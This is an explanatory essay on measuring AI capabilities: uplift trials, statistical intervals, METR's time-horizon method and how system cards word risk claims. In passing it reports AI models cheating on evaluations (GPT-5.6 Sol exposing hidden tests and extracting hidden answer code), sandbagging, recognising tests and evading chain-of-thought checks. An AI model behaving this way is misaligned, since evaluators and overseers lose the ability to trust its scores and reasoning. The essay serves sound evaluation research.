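*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten novices without a scientific background on written questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience on longer computing tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, but less accurate than the models working alone. The users evidently failed to draw out some of the models' ability, even though the tasks involved no laboratory work.

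Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only through practice, was a popular provisional explanation for the weak laboratory result. If it were correct, participants with good instructions would fail when they had to work with their hands. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They examined how participants chose the right materials and method for a task, a step that needed no manual skill.

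The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having requested the right materials. But many also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have raised the overall completion rate to 41%. Still, about half of the 60 went wrong before manual skill could decide the outcome, often after incorrect advice from a model.

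### Trials and newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. If they are right, the 2025 result is weak evidence about current models, and the participants' lack of skill would also matter less. But better advice on one step doesn't show that more people would finish the whole sequence, and only another laboratory trial could test that.

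Trials take so long that it is hard to avoid reporting results for outdated models. Four new frontier models appeared during the eight weeks of the biology trial, according to METR, and the results came out about six months after the last session. The persuasion experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, so some of their models were also old by the time of the follow-up. A negative result can become outdated with the next release, but a positive result is more likely to hold because later models will probably be at least as persuasive unless developers deliberately prevent it.

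METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to test the models released in between. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, much of which wouldn't need to be spent again to add another model. But each additional group would need more participants, because dividing 153 people further would leave even fewer successes to compare. The proposal depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after release, so it doesn't suit models with downloadable weights.

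Trials can also compare a new model with an older one on a shorter task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

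Everyone in the pilot worked with AI, so the figure measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the total benefit of using AI. It also comes from a single task, scored by a program's running time, and may differ for research that is harder to score. But a trial that takes hours instead of weeks is much easier to repeat when a new model appears. Anthropic had already released two newer versions of Fable by the time METR published the pilot.

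## Stating a capability as a number with its uncertainty

METR's figure of 1.8 means little unless the reader knows which two models and which task it refers to. A complete capability claim includes the model version, the set of tasks, the test conditions, the budget, the baseline, and the success rate with an interval. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open Erdős conjectures (2.9%, 95% interval 0.4% to 10.2%) with a Lean proof checker, one attempt per conjecture, and limits of $300 and 72 hours. Four other models solved none under the same limits.

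### Three successes in ten and none in thirty

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated computer network, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the rate $p$ at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

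$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k} = 0.025$$

The solution, 6.7%, is the lower end of the interval. The upper end, 65.2%, is the rate at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The usual shortcut, which takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable with so few attempts. Here it gives 2% to 58%, and for a model that never succeeds it gives an interval of zero width.

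Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at a task. Its success rate could still be above zero. The upper limit is the rate at which 30 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.095$$

The data are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 9.5%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so testers need about 300 attempts without a success to bring it down to 1%.

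A model with a true rate of 2% would fail all 30 attempts 55% of the time. Someone who made 200 attempts with it would have a 98% chance of at least one success, so 30 failures offer little reassurance when people can easily make many attempts and recognise a success. The limit applies only to the prompt, harness and budget used in the test. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If a broken tool stops every attempt at the same step, 30 failures are hardly more informative than one.

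Small samples also weaken comparisons between models. If an older model had failed all ten attempts on the network where Mythos Preview succeeded three times, the difference could still be due to chance. With two equally good models, all three successes would come from the newer one about one time in ten.

### Sixty gained, thirty lost

A comparison is more sensitive when both conditions use the same problems. Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 problems with an old prompt. With a new prompt it solves 60 that it had missed and misses 30 that it had solved, so its score rises by 3 points to 73%. Rerunning the old prompt would also change some answers, but about as many for the better as for the worse. The tester needs to know whether 60 against 30 is more lopsided than chance would make it. The paired test, which statisticians call McNemar's test, uses only the 90 problems whose result changed:

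$$z = \frac{60 - 30}{\sqrt{60 + 30}} \approx 3.2$$

If the prompts were equally good, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 0.2% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain is about 1.1 to 4.9 points. The new prompt therefore probably reveals something the old one missed, though the gain could be as small as one point. If each prompt had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 problems, the same scores would give a $z$ of only about 1.5, because one set might have been easier.

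The 0.2% is correct for a single comparison planned in advance, but too low for the best of many prompts. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This result passes the 0.25% threshold for 20 prompts but fails the 0.1% threshold for 50. A full grid of Baherwani and colleagues' 13 models, 17 fillers and three tasks would contain 663 comparisons. Even if filler had no effect, about 33 of them would pass the uncorrected 5% threshold.

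Correcting for hundreds of comparisons also hides real effects unless they are large. To avoid this, the tester can run a replication, comparing the best prompt with the old one on 1,000 new problems and applying the ordinary 5% threshold to that one comparison. The replication also gives a fairer estimate of the gain, since the best score in a search is usually partly due to luck. If 20 useless prompts each changed 90 answers, and their results were independent, the best would show a gain of nearly two points on average. Replication suits elicitation because the tester needs only one prompt that works. It's harder when new tasks are scarce, as with open conjectures.

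### METR's time horizon

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, so 40% on one benchmark may be more impressive than 80% on another. The time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, expresses difficulty as the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it for a suite of 228 software tasks. Several software engineers, typically about four, attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. The AI model then attempts each task repeatedly, and METR fits a curve to its results:

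$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes on the task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the values that best fit the model's results. The calculation does not use the time the model takes. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is 3.6, $\beta$ is 0.6 and $t$ is in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model then succeeds 77% of the time on 16-minute tasks and 23% of the time on tasks of just over four hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes, so anyone reporting a time horizon has to state the success rate used.

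When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's interim submissions contained code that revealed information about a hidden test suite. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

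| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model can get a passing mark, which is a different skill. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would discard the cheating attempts, since they are not attempts at the task as set. But when METR discarded them, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

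The first interval, from 5 to 40 hours, excludes both of the other estimates. It allows for chance in the results but not for the possibility that the scoring rule is wrong. Readers therefore need to know the rule as well as the interval.

### Human times and the choice of tasks

The estimate can also change when the tasks do, even if the model stays the same. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite and new test software. According to METR (2026), the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The suite is particularly weak on long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Sol's 11.3 hours therefore relies heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

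*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, tested how much errors in the human times affect the horizons. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Sol's lowest estimate anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

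The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. Such an error could arise if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

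Multiplying the human time by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than a straight line did.

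*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports a newer set of measurements. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A time horizon from the new suite shouldn't be compared directly with Sol's, because the January change of suite moved the estimates so much.

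OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' success on the work of OpenAI's own researchers, with quite different results. Agents' estimated success rate in October was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Extending a line through the two October figures gives a 50% success rate at a little over two hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

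Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that specialists might work up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, probably because the tasks are messier, although the extrapolation could also be off. His argument is a good reason not to apply a benchmark horizon to office work, but it doesn't show that the horizon is wrong for the benchmark's own tasks.

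### When elicitation can support a claim of absence

The best score found is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a developer that wants to say the model lacks a dangerous ability has to argue for an upper bound. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a coding model might plant in a company's software each month. It then builds a test that resembles the harmful task, gets the best performance it can from the model, and extrapolates from the result to the model's actual use.

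How good the elicitation has to be depends on where the danger comes from. If the worry is misuse, the bound holds if the testers have at least as much skill, labour and time as the misusers. A hundred full-time specialists could reasonably stand in for a lone attacker, but not for everyone who might download the model's weights. The bound also becomes outdated as elicitation methods improve. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can retest the model when a new method appears and restrict it if necessary.

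The argument is harder if the worry is that the model will do something in use that it withheld during testing. The developer can fine-tune the model on one set of tasks and measure it on another. The result is an upper bound if three premises hold:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises that underperformance.
3. The training removes whatever underperformance it penalises.

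The first premise fails if the model underperforms very selectively. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that training leaves out that task. Sampling more tasks would help, but there may be few realistic ones. This is a concern because training on other tests did not restore the sandbagging models' performance in the AI Security Institute's auditing game.

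The second premise requires a good enough standard for training the model. Training on human demonstrations rewards the model for matching the demonstrators, so it may not bring out skills that exceed theirs. It could even make the model worse if the model's best strategy is one that no person would use. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the grader must be able to tell a mediocre attempt from the model's best.

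Experiments with planted capabilities provide some support for the third premise, because fine-tuning often recovers most of the hidden skill. But experimenters can only check whether fine-tuning recovers a skill if they already know how to bring it out. The premise may also fail for ordinary reasons. If a model underperforms on one training task in 200, correcting this barely changes the average loss. In reinforcement learning, training can't reward the best strategy if the model never tries it, and testers can only suggest strategies they can think of.

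Some developers may prefer to prompt a version of the model they have trained to comply with every request. They must then argue that this training removed the common reasons for underperforming, such as refusal, and that deliberate sandbagging is unlikely. The evidence might be that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend from smaller models, or that it fails hard questions more often than easy ones. Both score patterns are weak evidence when the skill is unfamiliar, because nobody knows what normal scores look like. It has also become hard to argue that a model can't work out how to sandbag, now that many models can recognise a test.

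### How developers and evaluators word such claims

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes three kinds of evidence that a model poses low risk. The easiest to produce is a demonstration that the model is generally less capable than one already judged safe, but this is impossible for a model more capable than all earlier ones. A developer can also show that the model lacks an ability that an attack requires, which assumes that experts have correctly identified that requirement. The most direct evidence comes from simulating much of the attack with and without the model, as Active Site's laboratory trial did for novices in biology. Such a trial can give an upper limit on the model's effect, though with 153 participants Active Site's limit was loose.

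Developers usually announce their conclusions in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length from OpenAI's 2026 card for its GPT-6.2 models, which sorts the models by thresholds. OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach" it. Both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

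"Does not reach" is a yes-or-no verdict that doesn't indicate how close Sol came or how likely OpenAI thinks the verdict is to be wrong. The same card also contains reasons to doubt tests of this generation of models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading checks on its chain of thought. Scores on the high-level biology tests fell slightly. thezvi doubts that the models deserve the Critical rating in biology but is not confident of this, partly because they might be sandbagging.

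METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors and gave its time horizon as 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrote that it did "not believe" the model would enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The trend is weak evidence here, because the evaluation was meant to detect a model that had jumped ahead of the trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

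Evaluators have often relied on a model's written reasoning to judge whether it is underperforming on purpose. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing so. METR also had OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading. A similar review of GPT-6.2 Astra would be less reassuring, given what OpenAI reports about that model's chain of thought.

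A measured interval can also leave a threshold claim undecided. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI development, which Naam describes as AI doubling the company's pace of progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR then examined the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values below and above a doubling. METR's overall judgement was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

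Both ranges include the threshold of two, so Anthropic could be on either side of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
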